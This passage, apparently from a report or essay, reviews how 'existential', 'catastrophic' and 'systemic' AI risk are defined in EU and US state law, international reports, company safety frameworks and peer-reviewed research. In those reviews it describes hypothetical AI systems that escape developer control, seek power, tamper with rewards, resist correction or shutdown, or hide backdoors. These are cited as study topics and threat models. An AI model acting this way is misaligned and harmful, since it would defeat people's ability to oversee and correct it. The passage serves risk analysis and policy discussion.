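Pielke's commentary shows how a statutory definition can be useful, because it gave him a standard other than his own preference for criticising officials' wording. He compared the Act's terms with RAND's findings and concluded that climate change, though serious, is not an existential risk. He then pointed out that the president and several federal agencies had called it an existential threat.

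### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction sentence to the European Parliament in 2023, but the AI Act that the EU adopted the following year regulates "systemic risk" instead. Article 3 of the Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models.

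The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a figure a company can check without predicting what harm the model might cause. The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths, though the Act's preamble gives some idea of the scale its drafters had in mind. It mentions models that copy themselves or escape human control, but also a chain of events that affects "an entire city", which is far short of extinction.

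The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
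- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Under the Code, each company sets its own risk levels, defined mainly by what its models can do. A company that assessed loss of control properly would have to consider much of what worries people who talk about existential risk, but it would not have to decide whether anyone would survive.

"Systemic risk" isn't obviously clearer than "existential risk". Willis and colleagues note that the Department of Homeland Security uses it for a failure in one part of a connected system that spreads through the rest, which is close to what economists mean by it in banking. The EU's definition keeps the idea of spreading but ties it to a particular kind of AI model, so the term means something different in AI regulation than in banking supervision.

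### "Catastrophic risk" in American states

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 is much narrower than that bill and takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on making companies disclose what they do.

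The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

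- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Most ways for AI to cause human extinction would meet this definition because they would kill more than 50 people. But the definition requires a single incident, so it excludes the slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes, unless the whole process can be treated as one incident. The law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the armed forces lawfully used an AI model in a war that ended civilisation, the risk would not count as catastrophic under the California law.

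California law uses the term "catastrophic risk" to set legal duties for AI developers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose one. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks from models they use internally. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith.

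New York now uses the same definition. The original text of its RAISE Act used a different term, "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to the unofficial *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It repealed the earlier text and adopted California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026).

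Only California's law is in force now. The New York law and a similar one in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the California and New York laws. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

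Three states have adopted the same definition, which is good evidence that "catastrophic risk" is becoming a standard legal term in the United States. The threshold of more than 50 people is surprisingly low, though. A short-haul airliner carries that many, and most people who talk about AI catastrophes mean something bigger than a plane crash.

### International reports and technical standards

Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a regular scientific report on advanced AI. More than 100 experts now advise on it. Its second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. No chapter or section is titled "existential risk" or "extinction". Existential risk comes up mainly under "loss of control", which the table of contents lists as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability.

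The reports seem to use "loss of control" because it describes a situation that all their contributors can discuss, whatever they expect to follow from it. The advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and the senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of predictions of AI doom. Hostility to the subject of existential risk doesn't seem to be the reason. Kasirzadeh, whose paper on decisive and accumulative risk has "existential risk" in its title, was in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Bengio, who chairs the report, speaks freely about extinction elsewhere.

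The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. It argues that the definition limits the term to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk, but accepts in a footnote that even a permanent loss of control won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe. The footnote is more convincing, because a harmless program that nobody could ever delete would meet the definition.

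The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had already made this point with computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. It listed extinction as one of several hypothetical results of losing control, along with the "marginalisation" of humanity, and noted that researchers had described the routes to such outcomes only in general terms. It also noted that AI could cause a catastrophe while people were still fully in control of it, for instance if someone deliberately misused it. "Loss of control" is therefore not a substitute for "existential risk", and using one term for both would make it hard to ask how often one leads to the other.

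The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and warned that expert opinion "cannot replace research". It cited the 2023 statement on extinction as a sign of concern, but noted that the statement doesn't refer to loss of control. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention.

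These reports use "systemic risks" in yet another sense. The 2026 edition uses it as a heading for effects on jobs and on human autonomy, and puts loss of control in a different category. The EU's Code of Practice classifies loss of control as a systemic risk.

The United Nations has used "existential" more freely. RAND's report quotes a study for the UN's disaster-reduction office that defines existential risk as involving "either human extinction or the irreversible end of development", which is close to Bostrom's sense. In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted a Pact for the Future, which opens with a warning about "catastrophic and existential risks". The pact doesn't define the terms, so it shows that diplomats accept the phrase but not that they agree on its meaning.

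Technical standards cover existential risk much less. The AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 defines risk by probability and magnitude. It mentions catastrophic risks once, as a reason to stop developing or using a system until someone can manage them safely, but it doesn't define them and has no category for existential risk. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI covers 12 risks, from help with weapons to invented facts. NIST deliberately left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, saying there was no existing evidence to build on.

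The main international standards on managing AI, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, don't define existential risk either. They help an organisation deal with uncertainty about its own objectives. Human extinction would interfere with those objectives, but that fact is of little practical use to a manager preparing for a compliance audit.

### Company policies

California's law requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must now work with the state's definition even if they prefer other terms. Their policies are older than the law and are often revised, so the date of each version matters.

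In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people, and stated that this included "existential risk". The April 2025 version replaced that definition with one of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The change fits the milder public language that Sam Altman has adopted over the years, but OpenAI may only have wanted a clearer threshold, since "thousands" is more precise than "many".

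Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used "catastrophic risks" to mean large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened otherwise. This is a stricter condition than in California's SB 53, under which a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. If a terrorist group made a weapon faster with a model's help but could probably have made it without AI, Anthropic could have argued that the attack fell outside its definition, but the argument might not work under SB 53.

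The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without giving a number of deaths. It focuses on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. This is sensible for a laboratory, because engineers can test a model's abilities before anyone gets hurt, but outsiders will find it harder to tell how bad an outcome has to be before the policy covers it.

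Anthropic uses stronger language with investors. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company planned to warn them about "existential risks". Companies that sell shares have good reason to take such warnings seriously, because shareholders can sue over risks that the company hid. But lawyers writing these warnings try to leave nothing out, and they don't have to define each disaster precisely or say how likely it is. The phrase shows that Anthropic's lawyers consider existential risk a normal thing to mention. Investors can't tell from it whether Anthropic means extinction or something wider.

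### An accident that kills 60 people, and one that kills two million

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and cuts off the power to several hospitals. Sixty patients die before engineers shut the model down, but nobody else is hurt and there is little damage to property. In a worse version, the model disables power grids in several countries for weeks and two million people die. Civilisation recovers in both cases. The next table shows which definitions would cover a foreseeable risk of each accident.

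| Term | Threshold | 60 deaths | Two million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (US Act of 2022) | Human extinction | No | No |
| Global catastrophic risk (US Act of 2022) | Significant harm to civilisation on a global scale | No | Perhaps |
| Global catastrophic risk (UN paper quoted by RAND) | Over 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage | No | Only if the damage is large enough |
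| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Significant impact on the EU market, able to spread at scale | Perhaps | Yes, if it affects Europe |
| Catastrophic risk (California; New York and Illinois from 2027) | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control (2026 international report) | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | Perhaps |
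| Severe harm (OpenAI, 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2023) | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Yes |
| Severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025) | No figure | Unclear | Almost certainly |

Only the state laws clearly cover the hospital accident, and the American definition of existential risk covers neither case. A risk of 51 deaths can count as catastrophic under California law, while the threshold in the UN paper is about 200,000 times higher. Readers told that a model poses a "catastrophic risk" therefore need to know whose definition the writer is using.

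Whether a risk is catastrophic under California's law also depends on how the accident would happen. Suppose a model misreads a gauge at a chemical plant, a human engineer follows its advice, and the explosion kills 60 people, the same number as in the hospital example. The risk of this accident wouldn't be catastrophic under the law, because the model hasn't escaped control, committed anything like a crime or helped anyone to make a weapon.

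California's SB 53 uses another term, "critical safety incident", for accidents that have already happened. This includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but also any loss of control of a model that causes a single death or injury. Companies must report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but it applies the term to harm far smaller than anything philosophers would call existential.

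### Why drafters prefer thresholds

Reporting rules are one reason for setting thresholds below human extinction. An official needs to be able to say whether an accident was large enough to report, and a company needs to know in advance which accidents would be. A threshold of human extinction would be useless for this because no one would be left to make or receive a report.

SB 53 itself gives some evidence of what its drafters wanted. It tells a state department to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year. The department must consider whether companies can tell beforehand if the law covers them, whether the decision is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. A definition based on humanity's lost potential would do badly on all of these. (The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figure of 50 people will stay until legislators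 change it.)

Lawmakers also want to avoid arguments about words. CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, complained in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) of a "divisive and often confusing debate" over how to define and rank severe AI hazards, and warned that the confusion could hinder policymakers. A numerical threshold lets people who disagree about what AI might do vote for the same bill. For example, a legislator who thinks talk of extinction is silly can still support a law about cyberattacks and nerve gas. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) similarly uses the term "catastrophic harms" and includes loss of human control among them.

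The disadvantage is that a threshold doesn't distinguish between harms above it. Under SB 53, a company has the same basic duties whether its model might kill 60 people or everybody. The law lets a company set several levels of danger in its framework but doesn't require a separate one for extinction. It therefore omits a distinction that matters to people who, like Parfit, think extinction is much worse than any disaster that leaves survivors.

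### Does the term pass the test of official use?

"Existential risk" has official standing, though it is limited. A federal statute defines the term, RAND used that definition as the starting point for an official assessment that included AI, and UN documents also use the term.

But the term "existential risk" is hardly used in the regulation of AI. The American definition is part of a law about emergency planning and imposes no duties on developers. Lawmakers who did want to impose duties chose "systemic risk" or, as in California, "catastrophic risk", and standards bodies have no category for existential risk. These laws give the concept some support, because they cover several of the ways AI might destroy humanity, but they don't yet make "existential risk" a regulatory term.

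## Existential risk from AI in peer-reviewed research

Legislators mostly use other terms, but scholars have written about "existential risk" in refereed journals since Bostrom's 2002 paper. How much they seem to have written about AI depends on the search. Two recent reviews both used Scopus and Web of Science, databases that universities rely on to judge research. One team searched for papers about existential risk and AI and kept 81, while the other searched for papers about AI safety and kept 383, a small share of which discuss existential risk.

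### Eighty-one papers

Bareis and colleagues assembled the smaller collection to find out what scholars assume when they write about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched both databases for "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction" combined with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They also searched for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI". They kept only papers that were in English and mainly about existential risk, especially AI's role in it.

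| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Search results (159 from Scopus, 74 from Web of Science) | 233 |
| After removing duplicates | 188 |
| After checking abstracts | 110 |
| After reading the papers | 81 |

Many of the 81 papers define AI by comparing it with people. Some refer to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, or to benchmark scores. Others list the skills in which a dangerous system would have to outperform people, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. A "considerable proportion" connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or something similar, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire it. One author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality.

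The reviewers are right to object to this, because the usual argument for existential risk, like Wiener's 1960 warning, doesn't require a machine to feel anything. An author who makes sentience the turning point therefore has to defend a much harder claim for no benefit.

Bostrom's 2013 paper is a key reference for the concept of existential risk. Many authors attach dates or probabilities to the danger, while a few start from what people want to protect. Bajgar and Horenovsky begin with rights such as life, property and freedom from torture, so their approach could cover a robotic cleaner as well as a superintelligence. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, money and politics on which AI depends. Leggett is an exception, comparing runaway AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people for profit.

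Bareis and colleagues recommend that scholars and officials pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcomes and more to how AI is built, owned and used now. They would allow speculation but want authors to tie it to facts such as the supply of chips. They also list questions to ask of any paper on the subject, such as whether the author has switched from AI to artificial general intelligence without saying so, and whether the author or their employer gains from the attention.

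The questions are useful, but the recommendation doesn't follow from the findings. If many papers on a danger are weak, that could equally be a reason to write better ones. The review also describes how common each fault is only with phrases such as "many papers" and "a small number", so a reader can't tell whether a fault affects 20 of the 81 papers or 50. Some of the works it uses to illustrate the literature aren't journal articles, such as an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Its account of the politics is weaker still. It credits Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, although he is one of the idea's best-known opponents.

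Some of the 81 papers may not use the term "existential risk" for AI, since the search also accepted "catastrophic risk" and "human extinction", so the figure may overstate how many scholarly papers use the term. It also leaves out relevant work. The reviewers included only original articles, which excludes the books in which Bostrom and Ord made their fullest cases, and they would have missed a paper that used only the terms "superintelligence" or "misalignment". The search is now more than two years old, and the subject grew quickly after ChatGPT.

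### Two other counts

A broader search gives a much larger number. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They grouped the documents by how many references they shared (bibliographic coupling) and discarded groups on other subjects, such as medical papers that use "existential risk" for what a serious illness means to the patient. About 1,100 documents remained.

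The yearly total rose from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and AI was the most common topic, narrowly ahead of climate change. Most documents in the AI group use the term "existential risk", mostly to mean extinction. The totals include some papers that mention the term only in passing, and OpenAlex isn't limited to peer-reviewed work, so as estimates of the field's size they are probably too high by about as much as the figure of 81 is too low.

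Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, suspected that the public had come to see AI safety as a project about existential risk, and reviewed what safety researchers publish. In November 2023 they searched the same two databases as Bareis's team for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383 of the total.

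Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers by eight kinds of risk. The largest group is about "noise and outliers", meaning systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The smallest is about undesirable behaviour, such as machines that tamper with their own reward signal or resist correction. This group includes existential risk, with "some papers" discussing how a malevolent or superintelligent system might arise and how people could contain it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite three examples but do not say how many such papers there are.

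Very little peer-reviewed AI safety research before late 2023 was explicitly about existential risk. This is good evidence that AI safety is not just another name for existential risk research. It is weaker evidence of how much scholars wrote about existential risk, because a philosopher's paper on human extinction might contain none of the search words, while a paper on sorting blurry photographs would be counted if it called its method robust. Some technical work also matters for existential risk without mentioning it. For example, a method for making a machine accept being switched off is useful for both a warehouse robot and a system that could take over the world.

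### Philosophy

Philosophers, one of whom coined the term, use it most freely. Kasirzadeh's paper on decisive and accumulative existential risk appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, one of the discipline's main journals. The same journal published David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which argues against the idea that machines will keep improving themselves until they are as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice.

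According to Bareis and colleagues, Thorstad argues that such an outcome would need very fast growth over a long period, and that such growth normally runs into limits. New ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and transistors can't keep shrinking forever. He therefore asks for "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". If he is right, the sudden kind of takeover is much less likely, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative kind is largely unaffected because it doesn't need a superintelligence.

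Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon questioned the logic of the standard argument for existential risk in the journal *Ratio* in 2022. The argument has two main premises. The first is that AI will become superintelligent. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might have making paper clips as its only goal. Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first it means general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. In the second it means only skill at reaching a goal already set. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider making paper clips, while one with only the narrower skill might not be superintelligent in the sense the first premise requires.

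A defender can reply that enough skill at reaching goals would alone be dangerous, whatever one calls it. But this is a proper dispute about whether an argument is valid, and the paper uses "existential risk" in its title to name the subject of that dispute.

In 2024 Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini published a survey of the debate in *Philosophy Compass*, a journal that introduces philosophers to subjects outside their speciality. They examine the argument that advanced systems would tend to seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal, and the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad rejects, along with objections to each. They use the term "catastrophic risk" in their title, although much of what they discuss is the permanent loss of human control.

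Kirk-Giannini has also argued, with Simon Goldstein, that agents built around language models make an existential catastrophe less likely, because they think these agents are easier to align and understand than earlier kinds of AI system. Their paper is among Bareis's 81. It is hard to call either of them a believer or a sceptic, which suggests that at least some philosophers treat existential risk as a quantity that can go up or down rather than a cause to join.

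Philosophy journals still contain few outright critics of the idea of existential risk from AI. Swoboda and colleagues noticed that most criticism appears in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and that "hardly any" scholarly publications develop it in detail, though they name Müller and Cannon as an exception. They therefore set out three popular objections as premises and conclusions and tested them. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, so a critic might question the team's impartiality. Bareis's team also found few critics in the peer-reviewed literature, and called them "the stark exception".

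### Risk and futures research

In 2020 *Risk Analysis*, which had earlier published Matheny's article on extinction, published a paper by Boyd and Wilson whose title begins "Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers", which suggests that Bostrom's term had become easier to publish.

The subject has no journal of its own. Jehn and colleagues found that *Futures* and *AI & Society* published the most papers, with *Futures* mainly carrying general papers about existential risk and *AI & Society* carrying papers about AI. Their own review appeared in *Earth System Dynamics*, a geoscience journal. Authors who have to submit to journals in other fields benefit from referees who don't share their assumptions, but they also have trouble finding one another's work.

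Even *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, a journal about the loss of species and biodiversity, including past mass extinctions, has covered existential risk. In March 2025 it published ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species*, which asks "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) gives Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, but uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk because extinction is his subject.

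He is sceptical about most of the candidates. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone, and he thinks nuclear war is unlikely to do so directly, though it would leave the survivors less able to cope with other threats. Of the dangers from AI, he considers loss of control the most directly linked to extinction. A general AI with superhuman planning ability might treat human oversight as an obstacle and change the Earth's environment to suit its goals, killing people as a side effect. He adds that many leading researchers think this highly unlikely.

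ÓhÉigeartaigh used to run the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so biologists didn't reach the subject independently here. But the journal's editors, who accepted human extinction as a topic, were biologists and palaeontologists, who know a good deal about how species die out. The review also covers the field's critics, including those who think that talking about humanity as a whole obscures who causes the danger and who suffers from it.

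### Machine learning

At the main machine learning conferences, where most of the field's important refereed work appears, researchers usually name a technical fault and mention its consequences for humanity only in the introduction, if at all. In 2021 Alex Turner, who supported Coxon's warning five years later, presented "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" with colleagues at NeurIPS. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann published "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" at ICLR in 2024.

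"Goal misgeneralisation" is a typical term in this research. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used it in a 2022 ICML paper to describe systems that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran straight past it to the end. It had learned to go to the end of the level, which during training had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

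This result is understandably interesting to people worried about superintelligence, but the paper's title doesn't mention existential risk, probably because conference referees favour experiments. Researchers can count how often a program misses a coin, but they can't run an experiment in which humanity permanently loses its potential.

The term sometimes appears in paper titles. In 2025 ICML accepted "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, again including Krueger. They argue that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies all of these, institutions may gradually stop serving people, even if no machine rebels. ICML accepts position papers in a separate category for arguments about the field, so the paper's acceptance shows that referees at a leading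 conference considered the term suitable for a serious argument, not that it has become a term for technical results.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the vocabulary of 1,780 papers on AI safety with that of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, up to July 2025. AI ethics researchers mostly study unfairness and other present harms. Words for catastrophic risk appeared almost only in the safety papers, and words such as "injustice" almost only in the ethics papers. But most of the topics that distinguished the safety papers were narrower, such as hidden backdoors in models, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they are really doing.

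### General science, medicine and psychology

General science journals have printed warnings about extinction from AI, though not always using Bostrom's term. In May 2024 *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others, among them Krueger, Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, possibly leading to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". A month earlier, also in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, wrote about "extinction risk" from agents that plan far ahead.

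Both were policy articles, in which scientists argue for a course of action instead of reporting results. Their publication shows that the editors of a leading journal thought the danger worth discussing. The choice of "extreme" in the title resembles the choices of the lawmakers and company executives, who also tend to prefer words that more people will accept.

The full term appeared in another leading general journal in 2025, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on "existential risk narratives". The two researchers took no position on whether the narratives are true.

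In medicine, the best-known article is probably "Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence", which Frederik Federspiel and colleagues published in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. Most of it concerns surveillance, autonomous weapons and the health effects of mass unemployment. It then discusses self-improving general AI as a possible threat to human existence and calls for a halt to its development until there is effective regulation. Some of its authors were active in the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, which had long considered preventing a final catastrophe part of a doctor's job.

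*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 paper in *Scientific Reports*, names AI as one of the technologies that might cause human extinction. It describes studies in which psychologists put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. Most participants thought the difference between peace and a catastrophe that leaves some survivors was greater than the difference between that catastrophe and extinction, which is the opposite of Parfit's view. Their answers were closer to his when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

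Coleman, Caviola and colleagues returned to the subject seven years later in the same journal, with *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). This time the title and keywords use "human extinction" and "catastrophic risk", which are easier for outsiders to understand. Lucius Caviola worked on both papers, so they are better evidence of one psychologist's lasting interest than of a new branch of the discipline.

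### Reference works and classifications

Encyclopedias and subject classifications tend to lag behind research, so they are a fairly strict test of whether a term has become established. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which is refereed, includes a subsection called "Existential Risk from Superintelligence" in its entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. Vincent Müller wrote the entry, and two years later he argued that the case for existential risk confuses two kinds of intelligence. He evidently thought readers needed to know the term whether or not the argument behind it worked.

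The AI Risk Repository, a database that MIT researchers started in 2024, collects risks from existing lists and sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation and discrimination. None of the domains is called existential risk. The nearest heading, within the system safety domain, covers AI that pursues its own goals against human goals or values. The repository also records whether a person or an AI causes each risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release.

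"Existential" describes the severity of an outcome, not its cause. A pandemic that someone designed with AI's help and a takeover by a rogue system could both be existential, yet preventing them would require quite different people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, therefore classifies risks once by cause and again by severity. Existential risks are the most severe, followed by catastrophic risks, which affect roughly 10% of the world's people but allow an eventual recovery, and then by individual and local risks.

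Computer science has been slower to recognise the term. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2012 classification, which authors still use to label their papers, has no heading for existential risk, largely because it predates nearly all the refereed work on the subject. Someone who browses computing research by these headings will therefore not come across the term.

### A closed circle?

Some critics doubt that peer review means much in research on existential risk from AI. They suspect that the field is a small group of people who agree with one another, cite one another, and develop most of their ideas on websites.

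In a 2015 survey of the literature, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy observed that blogs, books and other unrefereed work dominated the debate about existential risk from AI, according to Bareis and colleagues. Safety research still depends heavily on such sources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to include preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers in their collection because no refereed conferences are devoted only to AI safety. Their earlier review left out LessWrong and the related AI Alignment Forum, though they acknowledged that these are the central places for some communities to discuss the subject. Machine learning as a whole relies on preprints because the field moves faster than peer review. Relying on blog posts is more unusual, and a scholar who never reads those forums will miss some of the main arguments.

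In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have formed a single "epistemic community", a group with shared ideas about what counts as knowledge. In their account, its forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions all reinforce one another. This is plausible, and the philosophers' careers give it some support. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, for example, both held fellowships from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the extinction statement. That doesn't mean their survey is unfair, and it discusses objections at length, but critics of existential risk arguments have had fewer fellowships available to them.

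Jehn and colleagues found that a small number of people write many of the papers across the whole field. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the papers. Around three-quarters of the authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. Several members of the team work at the institutions they studied, so they had little reason to exaggerate these findings. A few people write most of the documents on the general theory of existential risk and on feeding the world after a disaster, but this isn't true of the documents on AI.

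Co-authorship also suggests, though only weakly, that research in this area isn't closed to outsiders. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who works with whom in the two fields, and includes only authors with more than one paper in the data. That left 4,564 people, about 22% of the total, so nearly four in five authors had only one paper in the data. Many of them may have been students or junior colleagues of the regular contributors.

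The stronger evidence of insularity is that safety and ethics researchers rarely discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the 3,555 papers in their sample on how much each engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. The other 163 papers engaged more, but 32 of them rejected the other field's approach outright. Most of the 32 came from ethics researchers, some of whom argued that people who fear losing control of AI systems assume the systems work better than they often do.

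The exact figures deserve some caution. When the two researchers first checked a sample of the model's scores by hand, agreement was only moderate. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the final agreement was not independent. Still, even a large error would leave most papers in the disengaged group. Existential risk also seems unlikely to be the only cause. Some safety papers cover topics such as blurry photographs, which give them no particular reason to discuss injustice, and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to the other field, compared with 60% of the safety papers.

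People who reject the danger also use the term "existential risk" and publish in some of the same journals, which is the best reply to the charge that the field is a closed circle. Besides Thorstad, Müller and Cannon, these sceptics include B. V. E. Hyde, who calls it "utter folly" to feel moral concern about what happens a million years from now, in one of Bareis's 81 papers. In Jehn's study, the papers by Müller and Cannon and other sceptics fell into the same group as the warnings, which means that the two sides share many references.

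Writers can also change their position while still using the same terms. From the 81 papers, Bareis's team cite a 2019 article by Émile Torres in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as an example of a warning that general AI could appear suddenly and soon be followed by superintelligence. Five years later, Torres and Gebru published their attack on the movements behind such warnings.

"Existential risk" therefore passes the test of scholarly use. Researchers in several disciplines have used it in peer-reviewed work for more than two decades, including some who think the danger from AI is exaggerated or imaginary. The literature is uneven and has too few critics, but the test doesn't require every paper to be good. The term passes most clearly in philosophy and risk research. At machine learning conferences, a researcher can spend a career studying whether AI systems will resist being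 shut down without needing to use it.

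## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Most machine learning papers don't mention existential risk, but that doesn't show what their authors think about it. Two large surveys have results that seem to conflict but are compatible, because the questions were very different. In one, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. In the other, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

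### Asking for a probability

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. A refereed journal published the results in 2025. Katja Grace, who runs the survey for AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, described its methods in the organisation's *FAQ* in October 2025. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk wouldn't affect whether they took part. The team paid respondents $50 and sent reminders. About 15% of those contacted answered at least one question, and nearly all of them finished the survey.

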